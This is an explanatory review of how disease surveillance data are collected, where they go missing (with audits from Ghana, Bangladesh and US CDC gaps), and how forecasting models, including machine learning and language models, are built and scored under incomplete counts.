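# AI for disease surveillance and outbreak prediction with incomplete national health data

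## How disease surveillance works and what the models are asked to do

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data so that governments can act on it. Health ministries use it to notice outbreaks early, track persistent diseases such as tuberculosis, and judge whether vaccination and other programmes work. The International Health Regulations (2005), an agreement among the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), require every country to maintain a minimum capacity to detect, report and respond to outbreaks.

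Surveillance data are mostly counts of sick people. Clinics and laboratories send them to a district office, which sends them to the province, which sends them to the capital. The counts arrive late, officials revise them, and many sick people never appear in them. Epidemiologists have long used statistical and mathematical models to compensate for these problems, and they now use machine learning and language models as well. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026), a paper on surveillance in poorer countries, notes that AI does not observe disease directly and can only draw inferences from the data available to it. The same limit applies to the older models.

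### From one infection to the national count

Suppose a farm worker catches *Salmonella*, a gut bacterium that usually causes a few days of diarrhoea. She may never feel ill, in which case nobody will know she is infected. If she does fall ill, she may not go to a clinic. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) lists the reasons why people stay away: mild symptoms that pass on their own, cost, distance, stigma, or a legal status that makes a public clinic feel risky. Others seek help somewhere that doesn't report cases. People with suspected cholera in Bangladesh commonly go to pharmacies and other drug sellers, according to *National Hospital-Based Sentinel Surveillance for Cholera in Bangladesh*. The surveillance system it describes covered 22 hospital sites, and later 16 after a funding shortage.

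If a patient reaches a clinic, a health worker has to suspect the right disease, take a sample and send it to a laboratory that can test for it. Staff must then enter the result in the register under the correct code, copy the register onto a form and send it to the district. WHO's *Communicable disease surveillance and response systems* (2006), a guide for ministries checking their own systems, treats detection, registration, confirmation and reporting as separate functions, and any one of them can fail while the others work. In remote places, much of this still happens on paper.

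Gibbons and colleagues put numbers on the path. Start with 3,300 infected people. About 90% of them develop symptoms, 60% of those with symptoms go to a clinic, and the health service correctly diagnoses and reports 55% of those who go. The national count shows 1,000. That last 55% covers testing, recording and forwarding together, and no single step has to go badly wrong to produce it. If each of the three loses 18% of the patients who reach it (an even split, chosen for illustration), the path looks like this:

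| Step | People still in the system | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 3,300 | |
| Fall ill | 3,000 | 300 |
| Seek care | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Have a test and a correct diagnosis | 1,480 | 320 |
| Appear in the clinic's register | 1,210 | 270 |
| Appear in the national count | 1,000 | 210 |

Epidemiologists can estimate the number of infections from the number of reported cases by multiplying by 1/*x* for each step, where *x* is the probability that an infection passes that step. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* uses this method. With the figures above, the multipliers are 1.8, 1.7 and 1.1. Their product is about 3.4, so each reported case represents about 3.4 infections.

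The probabilities used in this multiplication have to come from other sources, such as household surveys or blood tests for past infection, and Gibbons and colleagues found that they differ by disease, country, age and sex. They also change during an outbreak. When newspapers cover a disease, more people go to the clinic and more doctors order the test. If the share of sick people who seek care rose from 60% to 80% in the example while infections stayed the same, the national count would rise from 1,000 to about 1,300, which would look like a growing epidemic to anyone who saw only the count.

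### The vocabulary of missing data

The ascertainment fraction is the share of true infections or cases that appear in the official count. In the *Salmonella* example it is 1,000 out of 3,300, or 30%. The fraction varies widely. Countries reported 8.4 million new tuberculosis diagnoses in 2025, or 79% of the estimated 10.6 million people who developed the disease, according to Smith (2026) in *WHO report*, a summary of WHO's latest global tuberculosis report. Rich systems miss cases too. The share in WHO's European Region is also about 79%, according to UNRIC's *The European Region misses 1 in 5 TB cases* (2026). The share was much lower for COVID-19 in the Spanish town of Borriana in March 2020, when laboratories there could test few people. *Underreporting of Cases in the COVID-19 Outbreak of Borriana (Spain)* puts it at 36 of 468 symptomatic cases, or 7.7%.

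These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. *Estimating the gap between clinical cholera and true community infections* estimated that in a Bangladeshi community where cholera is always present, only four of every 2,340 infections caused symptoms, and the surveillance system detected one of those four. The system therefore detected 25% of symptomatic infections, which is the useful figure if a health ministry wants to know how many sick people it misses. It detected about 0.04% of all infections, which is the useful figure if the ministry wants to know how widely the bacterium is spreading. The study also found that the timing of infections did not consistently match the timing of reported cases, so multiplying reported cases by a fixed number would not have shown how infections changed over time.

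Reporting completeness is the share of expected reports that arrive. If 200 clinics each owe the district a weekly form and 160 forms arrive, completeness is 80%. Timeliness is the share that arrive by the deadline. If 120 of the 200 do, timeliness is 60%. WHO's 2006 guide gives both formulas on the condition that the district knows how many reports to expect. Many countries therefore use "zero reporting", which requires clinics to send the form even in weeks with no cases. Where clinics report only when they have cases, the district can divide only by the number of forms it received. The same 120 punctual forms then give a timeliness of 75% (120 of 160), and the district cannot tell a clinic that has stopped reporting from one with no cases.

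A case count means little without the share of health facilities that reported. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response Technical Guidelines, Booklet Four* (2019), the manual on which many African countries model their systems, gives the example of a district that reports two cases of measles in a month. It matters greatly whether 100% of the facilities sent a report or only 20%.

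Even if every clinic in the *Salmonella* example reported on time every week, the ascertainment fraction could still be 30%, because people can drop out before anyone fills in a form. *Hantaviruses at the human-animal-environment interface*, a review of a group of viruses that rodents carry, reports that in one large outbreak in Croatia, a country with good laboratories, health authorities were never notified of 14.6% of hospitalized patients. The review calls treating "the absence of reports as evidence of absence" the most consequential error in its field. Published completeness figures also need checking because authors define the term differently. Gibbons and colleagues use "reporting completeness" for the share of patients at clinics whom the service correctly diagnoses and reports, but the term also commonly means the share of boxes filled in on the form.

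Reports also arrive late. The reporting delay is the time between when a case occurs and when it appears in the data. Our farm worker might fall ill on a Monday, see a nurse on Thursday, and have a laboratory result the following Wednesday. If the clinic sends its form on Friday and the district adds up the forms a few days later, officials in the capital learn of her case more than two weeks after her first symptoms. Under the WHO African guidelines, the most dangerous diseases should be reported within 24 hours, and the rest weekly or monthly.

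Because some reports arrive late, the case count for a given week keeps rising after it is first published. A week first reported with 60 cases may have 90 a month later. Counts can also fall when laboratories rule out suspected cases or clerks delete duplicates. Any change to a published figure is a data revision, and the dataset as it stood on a given past date is a data vintage. A fair test of a model on a past outbreak uses the vintages from that time, because they contain the incomplete figures that officials had.

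### Counts from clinics and signals from elsewhere

The reporting described so far is indicator-based surveillance, in which clinics and laboratories routinely send in counts of defined diseases. Because the categories are fixed, a case of measles means roughly the same thing in March as in June, so counts from the two months can be compared. But the system counts only the diseases on its list, and only after a patient has passed the steps above. Idahor, Esomu and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI*, add that it often yields incomplete data on newly emerging diseases, for which there may be no box on the form and no test in the laboratory.

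Event-based surveillance means searching news, rumours, social media and informal reports for signs of an outbreak. The source might be a local newspaper or a village head who phones the district about five unexplained deaths. Idahor and colleagues describe several systems that automate the reading, including WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources and the Public Health Agency of Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans online news and raised early alerts in the 2003 SARS outbreak.

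Such signals can come before any laboratory result and from places with no clinic, but they have no denominator. Ten news stories about fever could be ten outbreaks or one outbreak in ten newspapers, and a district without journalists produces none. Officials have to check each signal by phone or visit before it is of much use. Ministries therefore run both kinds of surveillance side by side, and the *Uganda 3rd IDSR Tech Guideline* (2021) treats the two together as the backbone of the country's system.

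### Five tasks

Officials use surveillance data for different purposes at different times, and a model that works well for one purpose may be useless for another.

The first task is to detect an outbreak, which means deciding whether this week's data are unusual enough to send someone to investigate. The simplest method is a threshold, where the surveillance officer acts when cases exceed a set number or the normal level for the season. Because outbreaks are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the times it goes off. Suppose five of 1,000 weekly district reports coincide with a real outbreak, and an alarm catches all five but also goes off by mistake for 2% of the others. It produces about 20 false alarms and five true ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real outbreaks, is 20%, even though it classifies about 98% of the reports correctly.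 A team with one vehicle will soon stop responding when most alarms are false.

Nowcasting means estimating the current or recent case count, allowing for cases not yet reported. For example, if 60 cases have been reported for last week, and past experience suggests that about a third of that week's cases are still unreported, the nowcast is 90. Real methods are more careful and give a range.

A forecast gives the probability of what will be observed at a future date, for example an 80% chance that next week's count of reported cases will fall between 80 and 130. Because the reported count depends on the health service as well as the disease, a forecaster has to predict how both will behave, including disruptions such as a laboratory running out of test kits.

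Estimating the true size of an outbreak depends on the ascertainment fraction and requires information from outside the routine counts. Besides household surveys and blood tests, Gibbons and colleagues describe using infections in returning travellers. This method multiplies the share of travellers who come home infected by the population of the country they visited. If 3 in 10,000 visitors to a country of 20 million return infected, the estimate is 6,000 infections, regardless of that country's own count. The method's weak point is its assumption that visitors run the same risk as residents, even though visitors sleep in hotels and drink bottled water.

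Scenario projections estimate what would happen if stated assumptions held, such as a vaccination campaign reaching 70% of children by June. They do not predict that the assumptions will hold, which makes them hard to check. Once the ministry has vaccinated, nobody can observe how the epidemic would have gone without vaccination, so the most useful projections often cannot be confirmed.

### The models

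Transmission models represent the spread of infection. The classic model divides a population of size N into people who are susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered. New infections per day equal β × S × I / N, where β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and recoveries per day equal γ × I. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 (an infectious period of five days), one case infects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 others at the start. That number is the reproduction number, R, and an epidemic grows while it is above 1. To connect the model to data, the modeller adds a reporting layer, in which expected reports equal infections times the ascertainment fraction, shifted by the reporting delay. Transmission models are well suited to scenarios, because a vaccination campaign can be represented as a change in S and a school closure as a change in β. Their results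 also depend on how accurate the reporting layer is. *Updating Reproduction Number Estimates for Mpox in the Democratic Republic of Congo* explains that one method of estimating R for mpox assumes that reporting stays stable over the period and that every case has the same chance of being reported. The study took its reporting rate, 41%, from a household survey after one outbreak in 2013.

Statistical time-series models extrapolate from past counts and leave out the biology. In the simplest version, next week's count is a constant, plus a fraction of this week's count, plus random noise whose size the modeller estimates from past errors. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models extend this to several past weeks, trends and past errors. They run on a laptop and produce ranges as well as single numbers. They do well with diseases that follow a regular season, but less well with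 a new variant or a sudden change in testing, because nothing in the history resembles it.

Machine-learning models, such as neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, learn a relation between many inputs and future case counts without being told its form. The inputs can include rainfall, temperature, travel and the amount of virus in wastewater. With enough examples, these models find patterns that a modeller would not have specified. National data rarely supply enough, since ten years of weekly counts for one disease come to about 520 data points. A model also learns patterns in how clinics report cases. If clinics in the hills stop sending forms whenever the roads flood, the data will link heavy rain to fewer reported cases, and the model will reproduce that link.

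Time-series foundation models are an attempt to get around the shortage of data. Developers train one large neural network on a very large number of time series from many fields, such as electricity use, traffic and retail sales. Users then apply it to a new series with little or no further training, which makes it appealing for a country with only three years of digital records. It is still unclear how much patterns in electricity demand have in common with patterns in cholera cases, or with counts that officials revise for weeks after first reporting them.

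Language models can turn thousands of news stories or clinic notes into a table of places, dates and symptoms, which makes them well suited to event-based surveillance. They can also produce a forecast directly from a written account of an epidemic and its recent counts. An agent is a language model that can use tools over many steps. It might search for the latest bulletin, clean the data, write and run the code for a transmission model, and draft the summary. Because language models are trained on much of the internet, one asked to "forecast" the COVID-19 wave of January 2021 may have been trained on text describing how the wave ended. This is a case of information leakage, in which a model being tested uses information that did not exist at the time of the supposed forecast.

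In practice, teams combine these families of models. They may use a neural network to estimate β in a transmission model, and they often average the forecasts of several models into one, called an ensemble.

### How forecasts are scored

Forecasting models are usually judged against a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast such as "next week equals this week", with a range around it based on past changes. This baseline is surprisingly hard to beat when an epidemic is flat, and a complicated model that does worse is not useful for forecasting. Some evaluations use a more demanding baseline, such as the ARIMA model in *EpiFlow* (2026), which tests a way of using wastewater data.

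A forecast also needs an accurate measure of its uncertainty. It is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. The common check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. If a team issues 80% intervals for 50 provinces, about 40 of the outcomes should fall inside. If only 29 do, coverage is 58%, the intervals are too narrow, and a hospital that planned for the top of the range can run out of beds more often than it expected. Good coverage doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, though. A team could score exactly 80% by giving extremely wide intervals for 40 provinces and intervals that miss for the other ten.

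Evaluators want one number that rewards narrow ranges and penalizes misses. For years the main candidate was the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. An outcome with a stated probability of zero scores minus infinity, so the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the score off at −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the cut-off stops the score from being "proper". A score is proper when forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report what they believe. The logarithmic score also needs the full probability distribution, but teams in the COVID-19 pandemic submitted a median and a set of intervals to a forecast hub, a shared platform that collects forecasts before the outcome is known. *Data-Centric Epidemic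 Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the resulting move to interval-based scores.

The one now in general use is the weighted interval score, or WIS. It starts with a score for a single interval. Let the interval run from *l* to *u*, let *y* be the outcome, and let α be the share of outcomes that the interval should miss (0.2 for an 80% interval). Then:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

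The first term is the width of the interval. The second is zero if the outcome lands inside, and it weighs more heavily the surer the forecaster claimed to be: 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval and 100 for a 98% one. For a forecast with median *m* and K intervals, Bracher and colleagues combine the pieces as follows:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

The sum Σ runs over the K intervals. The result is in the same units as the data, such as cases, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives only a single number, it equals the absolute error.

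If a forecast has a median of 100 cases and an 80% interval from 80 to 130, and 150 cases occur, its weighted interval score (WIS) is 33.3. The interval is 50 wide, and the outcome is 20 above its upper limit, which adds a penalty of 10 × 20 = 200. The interval score is therefore 250, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.1 to give 25. The median is off by 50, which is multiplied by 0.5 to give another 25. The sum, 50, is divided by 1.5 to give 33.3.

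A second forecaster keeps the same median but narrows the interval to 95 to 105. The width drops to 10, but the outcome lies 45 above the top, which adds 450. The interval score is 460, its weighted value is 46, and the WIS is (25 + 46) / 1.5 = 47.3. The medians are the same, so the narrower interval accounts for the whole 14-point increase over the first forecast. If 103 cases had appeared instead, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with 1.7 against 4.3.

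These scores are easier to interpret when compared with a baseline's. Suppose the baseline takes last week's count of 90 as its median and gives an 80% interval of 60 to 120. Its WIS for an outcome of 150 is 44. The wide forecast beats the baseline with 76% of that score, while the narrow one does worse, at 108%. Evaluators prefer such ratios because raw scores grow with the size of the epidemic, so one large province can outweigh thirty small ones. The relative WIS in *EpiFlow* compares many models by taking the geometric mean of each model's pairwise score ratios.

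The COVID-19 hub used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, which made it harder for a forecast to score well by luck. Using the weighted interval score (WIS) still involves a choice about which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80. The logarithmic score slightly favours the first, because its wider spread gave a little more probability to extreme values. The WIS, where lower is better, favours the second, 87.8 to 103.9, because it was closer to the outcome. They argue that a hospital planning its beds would also prefer the second. But the WIS penalises an overestimate of 50 cases as much as an underestimate of 50, and few hospitals would consider those errors equally bad. Bracher and colleagues accept that the right score depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and leave the question of what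 health officials would choose to further research.

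## What audits show about the completeness of national data

Official counts are the training data for most epidemic models and the benchmark for most forecasts. Researchers audit these counts by comparing what reached the health ministry with what should have reached it. They download the national database, calculate completeness and timeliness, check the figures against clinic registers and interview the staff who fill them in. Several teams have done this in Ghana, at different levels of the same system, and their results are not fully consistent.

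### Ghana's reporting rates

Ghana adopted the WHO African reporting guidelines in 2002. Clinics fill in paper forms, and since 2012 district officers have typed them into a national online database, DHIMS2. *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology and applied biostatistics* (Dzramado, Lasim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and official reports. It cites a Ghana Health Service report in which national completeness rose from 52% in 2012 to 89% in 2015, and attributes the increase to mobile-phone reporting and more feedback from supervisors.

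Ojo, Asiedu and colleagues (2017) found a similar rise in the monthly reports of all 216 districts in *District health information management system as a tool*. Completeness was never above 60% before the database existed and reached 91% in 2016. Timeliness rose from at most 18% to 84%. For the earlier years, they relied on paper summaries still in the archive, where a form that was lost after it arrived can't be distinguished from one that never arrived. Some of the rise may therefore reflect better filing.

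Other countries improved when they moved to the same family of software. In Uganda, the share of districts sending in less than half of their outpatient reports fell from 70% to 1% in one year, according to *Strengthening district-based health reporting through the district health management information software system*. *Converting the existing disease surveillance from a paper-based to an electronic-based system* covers Lebanon's switch through 2017. Laboratory reporting there was 71% complete when the new system reached the laboratories, 75% after one round of staff training and 86% after a second, so the training probably mattered as much as the software.

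National averages hide much of the variation in reporting. Adokiya, Awoonor-Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the reporting completeness and timeliness of the integrated disease surveillance*, counted the surveillance forms from Upper East Region, one of Ghana's poorest. Monthly completeness rose from 89% in 2012 to 98% in 2013, and monthly timeliness from 37% to 74%. Weekly reporting, which matters more for spotting an outbreak, was much worse. In 2012 only 567 of 4,940 weekly forms arrived, or 11% (the paper misprints this as 14%). In 2013 weekly completeness was 91%, but only 24% of the forms arrived on time.

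The reporting deadlines themselves delay the data. A clinic's weekly form is due at the district the following Tuesday, and the figures are due in the capital the Monday after that. January's monthly figures are due in the capital on 5 March, so a forecaster using the monthly series would be more than a month behind even if every report arrived on time.

The denominator of a completeness rate also needs checking, because it may leave out facilities that don't report. Adokiya and colleagues examined two districts with nine health facilities and excluded one, a private clinic, because it sent no surveillance data. The other eight scored 100% in 2013. Including the clinic would have lowered the figure to 89%, or 96 of 108 forms.

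Combining reports can also hide gaps in the data. If a health centre receives forms from four of its five village posts, adds them up and sends one form to the district, the district records a complete report. *Evaluation of public health surveillance system performance in Dangila district, Northwest Ethiopia* describes this happening. Weekly completeness was 100% at the district office and lower at each level below it.

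Published summaries of audits can also be wrong. Dzramado and colleagues cite two papers by Adokiya's team for completeness of 76% to 78% in districts in northern Ghana and 94% for the region, but none of these figures appears in either paper. They also report that tuberculosis reporting in one municipality fell from 89% to 71% complete during the COVID-19 pandemic, but neither number is in the study they cite. Neither end of their headline range for Ghana, 71% to 94%, can therefore be traced to the source cited for it. Modellers should take completeness figures from the original count of forms.

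### Complete reports that disagree

A form that arrives on time can still contain the wrong number. *Evaluation of the integrated disease surveillance and response system* (Adokiya, Awoonor-Williams and colleagues, 2015) compared the weekly and monthly case counts from Upper East Region. Clinics draw both from the same registers, so a year of weekly counts should add up to roughly the same total as a year of monthly ones. The table shows both, along with the share of forms received, which comes from the team's 2016 paper.

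| Upper East Region | 2012, weekly | 2012, monthly | 2013, weekly | 2013, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected forms received | 11% | 89% | 91% | 98% |
| Suspected cholera cases | 102 | 257 | 2 | 23 |
| Suspected meningitis cases | 397 | 392 | 88 | 6 |

Missing weekly forms could explain the cholera gap in 2012, but the same forms were missing for meningitis, which shows no such gap that year. Clinics with meningitis patients may have been more likely to report. In 2013 nearly all the forms arrived, yet the weekly and monthly totals agreed even less. If the monthly totals are right, the weekly total was far too low for cholera and far too high for meningitis. Dividing the weekly counts by the completeness rate would not have corrected them for either disease.

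The interviews suggest some causes. Clinics reported by paper, phone and text message, and district staff were unsure which version to enter. The monthly data for 2013 listed 15 confirmed meningitis cases but only six suspected ones, which is impossible if every confirmed case begins as a suspected one. Managers said someone had swapped the two numbers. The database displayed a zero as a blank, so nobody could tell a month without cholera from a month without a report, which defeats the purpose of zero reporting. One surveillance officer said that clinics recorded the diseases for which the national health insurance paid most readily. That is worse for a model than random error because it consistently pushes the counts of some diseases in one direction.

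### People who never reach a clinic

Reporting completeness takes no account of sick people whom no clinic registers, and the tuberculosis study behind the misquoted figures is a good illustration.

*Evaluation of tuberculosis surveillance system in a municipality in Ghana* (Owusu, Poku and colleagues, 2024) covers La Nkwantanang Madina, a municipality of about 138,000 people near Accra, from 2018 to 2020. The evaluators interviewed 40 people and reviewed the registers of the five treatment centres. Staff had filled in almost every required field, and the evaluators rated data quality as good. But the centres found 101 cases in 2018, 94 in 2019 and 75 in 2020, when planners expected a little over 200 a year. Detection fell from 50.5% of expected cases to 35.9%.

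Many patients dropped out at the laboratory stage. Only one laboratory in the municipality could run the standard genetic test. A courier was supposed to collect sputum from the other centres twice a week but often did not come, and staff threw away samples more than two weeks old. Of the samples that reached the laboratory in 2020, 33.6% never produced a result. Some coordinators chased results or sent samples elsewhere at their own expense. One staff member said that she pencilled in missing follow-up results before inspection visits, so the inspections gave staff a reason to make the registers look complete.

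The expected number of cases is also an estimate. Owusu and colleagues note that Ghana's 2013 national survey put tuberculosis at 290 per 100,000 people, about four times WHO's figure of 71 for that year. A detection rate based on the WHO figure would have been far too high. According to *Diagnosis of tuberculosis among COVID-19 suspected cases in Ghana*, health services formally report only about a third of the country's cases.

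Death counts are also incomplete. About 40% of deaths in Ghana happen outside health facilities, and estimates based on facility data do not systematically include them, according to *Exploring the Various Sources of Mortality Estimation in Ghana*. The assumption that deaths are harder to miss than cases is therefore weak in Ghana, though epidemiologists often use death counts for that reason when case counts look doubtful.

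### Which data suit forecasting

Countries with several surveillance systems can choose between them. *A Framework for Evaluating the Use of Surveillance Systems* (Maroufi, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2025) rates New Zealand's ten sources of influenza data for use in machine learning, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight attributes: timeliness, sensitivity, specificity, representativeness, coverage, robustness, completeness and length of history. It then takes two weighted averages of the scores, one for training a model and one for forecasting one to four weeks ahead. Timeliness has a weight of 0.25 for forecasting and 0.05 for training, while length of history has weights of 0.05 and 0.18.

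| System | Score for training | Score for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Community study with weekly surveys and laboratory tests | 4.09 | 4.20 |
| Surveillance of severe respiratory infections in hospitals | 4.10 | 4.05 |
| National hospital dataset | 4.33 | 3.55 |
| Telephone health line | 2.91 | 3.20 |
| Google Flu Trends (discontinued) | 1.85 | 2.50 |

The national hospital dataset is the most complete source and the best for training. Its records go back to 1999, but hospitals' figures take a month or more to reach it. The community study and the hospital surveillance are faster and confirm influenza in the laboratory, though each covers only part of the country. It makes sense to train on the national dataset and update the forecast from one of the faster sources, and Maroufi and colleagues recommend combining sources.

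The monthly hospital dataset has a higher average score for forecasting than the telephone line, which has new figures every day, because it scores higher on all seven other attributes, and together they outweigh its timeliness score of 1. But month-old data are a serious handicap in forecasting next week's cases, however well the dataset scores on the other attributes. The scores also rest on expert judgement. Maroufi and colleagues did not run forecasts on each source to see whether the highest-rated data gave the smallest errors.

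Case counts also take much longer to settle in some countries than in others. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, showed this for influenza-like illness in several Latin American countries by plotting reported cases against the final counts, after weeks of corrections. They presume that the faster countries have better surveillance, but they do not test this. A single model for the whole region would need each country's revision history, or it may mistake slow reporting in one country for a fall in illness.

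### Random gaps and administrative ones

How much harm missing data do depends on why they are missing. If forms go missing by chance, the ones that arrive resemble the missing ones, and an analyst can scale up the total. But the forms that arrive are misleading about the rest if the others are missing because of the outbreak or because someone withheld them.

In the United States, Washington State's 2018 data on legionellosis, the group of infections that includes legionnaires' disease, had a gap that was close to random. The state's weekly reports were missing from week 22 to week 51, and it caught up in the last week of the year. *Evolution and main causes of the rising legionellosis incidence* gives no cause for the gap, and nothing suggests that it was related to the amount of disease. The paper spreads the 34 delayed cases over the missing weeks using the seasonal pattern of 2013 and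 2014. This works for an analysis done years later, but anyone following the weekly figures in 2018 would have had no data from the state for about seven months and then, possibly, an apparent outbreak.

Federal decisions caused other gaps in American data. The rule requiring hospitals to report COVID-19 and influenza admissions lapsed at the end of April 2024 and returned that November. Reporting was voluntary in between, so a drop in reported admissions could mean fewer patients or fewer hospitals reporting. A 43-day government shutdown, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, interrupted routine publication by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

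Jeremy Jacobs of Vanderbilt University and colleagues audited the CDC's public data catalogue on 28 October 2025 and found that the agency had stopped updating 38 of the 82 databases it used to update at least monthly (HealthDay, *Long pauses in CDC surveillance databases may compromise public health decision making*, 2026). The government shutdown explains little of this, since 34 of the 38 had no entries from the previous six months, and by 2 December, almost three weeks after the government reopened, the agency had updated only one.

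All 33 of the vaccination databases in the group had stopped, against five of the other 49. Chance breakdowns would not produce that pattern. AJMC (2026) calls the pauses unexplained, though it also lists policy shifts, staff losses and budget constraints as contributing factors. Scientific American's *A 'shadow CDC' is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* reports them alongside cuts to the CDC under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. The audit's findings are consistent with a political decision, but also with the closure of one office that maintained all 33 databases. In September 2026, GMJ News' *CDC Data Gaps Create 'Dangerous Blind Spots' in Disease Tracking, Researchers Warn* also reported restricted access to CDC data on influenza and other communicable diseases.

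Tanzania is a much clearer case of political suppression. Its government stopped publishing COVID-19 counts in the spring of 2020, when the total was about 500 cases. President John Magufuli declared the country free of the virus that June, and regular figures resumed only in 2021, after his death. In an international dataset, the cumulative total stayed flat for about a year, as it would have if the epidemic had ended. No statistical method can recover the missing case counts from that series alone.

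### Gaps caused by lack of money and by the outbreak itself

Surveillance in poorer countries often depends on foreign donors. In La Nkwantanang Madina, Owusu and colleagues found that the government paid most of the salaries, while the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria covered most of the spending on administration, training, monitoring and logistics. Community volunteers took no part in finding cases because the municipality had no money to pay them. A funding shortage also shrank Bangladesh's cholera surveillance.

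Donors have cut health aid since 2025. In a system financed like Ghana's, cuts would probably affect couriers, training and supervision visits before nurses' salaries. Clinics would keep treating patients but fewer of them would be counted, so a model's output would falsely show health improving. Strikes and fighting damage the data more because they can close clinics altogether. Fighting also drives people into crowded camps, where cholera and measles spread easily, so reports can stop in the places where cases are rising.

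An outbreak can also overwhelm the system that counts cases. Laboratories run short of tests, as they did in Borriana in March 2020, and staff fall ill or refuse dangerous work. Under-detection has also been a problem in the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When the share of missed cases grows with the epidemic, reported cases rise more slowly than actual cases.

An outbreak can also disrupt data on other diseases. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on Tuberculosis and HIV services in Ghana* projected the earlier trend in tuberculosis notifications into 2020 and compared it with what clinics reported. In April 2020, the first full month of the pandemic in Ghana, the projection was 1,220 cases (95% interval 1,154 to 1,285), but clinics notified 970, a shortfall of 20.5%. The shortfall grew to 32.7% in May. This comparison shows when notifications fell, but not how much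 of the fall came from patients staying away, clinics failing to test patients, or a real decline in illness.

Owusu and colleagues point to missed testing in their municipality. They suggest that staff screened some outpatients for COVID-19 and overlooked tuberculosis, and they report that some laboratory staff were reluctant to work on sputum because of the pandemic. A model trained on data from those months would learn that tuberculosis falls when COVID-19 arrives. It would forecast too few tuberculosis cases in the next respiratory epidemic, and if staff again missed tests, the reported counts would appear to confirm the forecast.

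## What theory says can be inferred from incomplete counts

A little algebra shows why the fall in Ghana's tuberculosis notifications in 2020 is hard to interpret, what officials can still learn from incomplete counts, and where they need other information.

### How a changing ascertainment fraction distorts the trend

Let *I* be the true number of cases in a week, *a* the ascertainment fraction and *C* the number of reported cases. Then C = a × I. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log C = log a + log I, and subtracting last week's equation from this week's gives:

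growth in reported cases = growth in true cases + change in log a

Growth here means the change in the logarithm of the count from one week to the next, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. If the ascertainment fraction, the share of cases the health service finds, is constant, reported cases grow at exactly the true rate, whether that share is 80% or 3%. If the fraction changes, reported growth equals true growth plus the growth of the fraction.

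| Week | True cases | Ascertainment fraction | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 34% | 374 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 29% | 351 |

In this example the epidemic grows by 10% a week, or 0.095 in logarithms. The log of the ascertainment fraction falls by 0.163 in the first interval, so the reported trend is 0.095 − 0.163 = −0.067 (after rounding), a decline of about 6.5% in reported cases. The second interval is similar. Officials who see only the last column will conclude that the epidemic is shrinking. Any fall in the fraction of more than about 9% a week hides growth of 10%.

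The error carries over to the reproduction number, R. In the basic transmission model, R equals 1 plus the ratio of the growth rate to the recovery rate, a relation set out in *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026). With an infectious period of five days, the true R in the table is 1.07 and the estimate from reported cases is 0.95. Because the estimate is below 1, an official could relax control measures while infections were rising.

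*High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* estimated how fast COVID-19 was growing in China in early 2020 and reran the analysis under 23 assumptions about surveillance. Assuming that surveillance missed a constant share of infections moved the estimated start of the outbreak earlier but did not change the estimated growth rate. If surveillance had improved during January, the true growth rate would have been lower than the estimate.

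In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated epidemics among a million people to measure how changes in testing distort estimates of R. In their base case, the health service detected 10% of cases, with an average delay of 6.6 days. The estimates were sound as long as the detected fraction held steady, too high when it rose and too low when it fell. An abrupt change in who could get a test temporarily threw the estimate off by up to a factor of two.

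One warning sign is a shift in the share of tests that come back positive. This share tends to shift when the fraction of cases detected changes, but it also shifts when laboratories test more people for every true case, which does not bias the estimate of R. Of the problems examined, a change in the reporting delay was the hardest to notice, because it biased the estimate but left the share of positive tests roughly constant.

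Ascertainment fractions vary this much in practice. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* cites estimates that health services detected 6.9% of COVID-19 infections worldwide and 44.6% in high-income countries. Within Spain, the estimated fraction ranged from 29.3% in the Canary Islands to 61.9% in La Rioja, and it rose over time. Regional differences can distort a national trend even when every region's fraction is constant. If an outbreak of 1,000 infections a week died out in La Rioja and one of the same size began in the Canary Islands, the weekly national count would fall from 619 to 293.

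Some comparisons remain valid even when the fraction of infections that gets reported changes. Suppose two variants of a virus circulate in the same city, and reported cases go from 100 to 150 for variant A and from 400 to 300 for variant B. The ratio of A to B has doubled. If clinics detect both variants equally well, a change in testing cannot explain this, because it would affect both counts in the same proportion. The ratio therefore shows that A is spreading faster than B, but not whether infections with either are rising. It misleads if one variant is milder and sends fewer people to the clinic.

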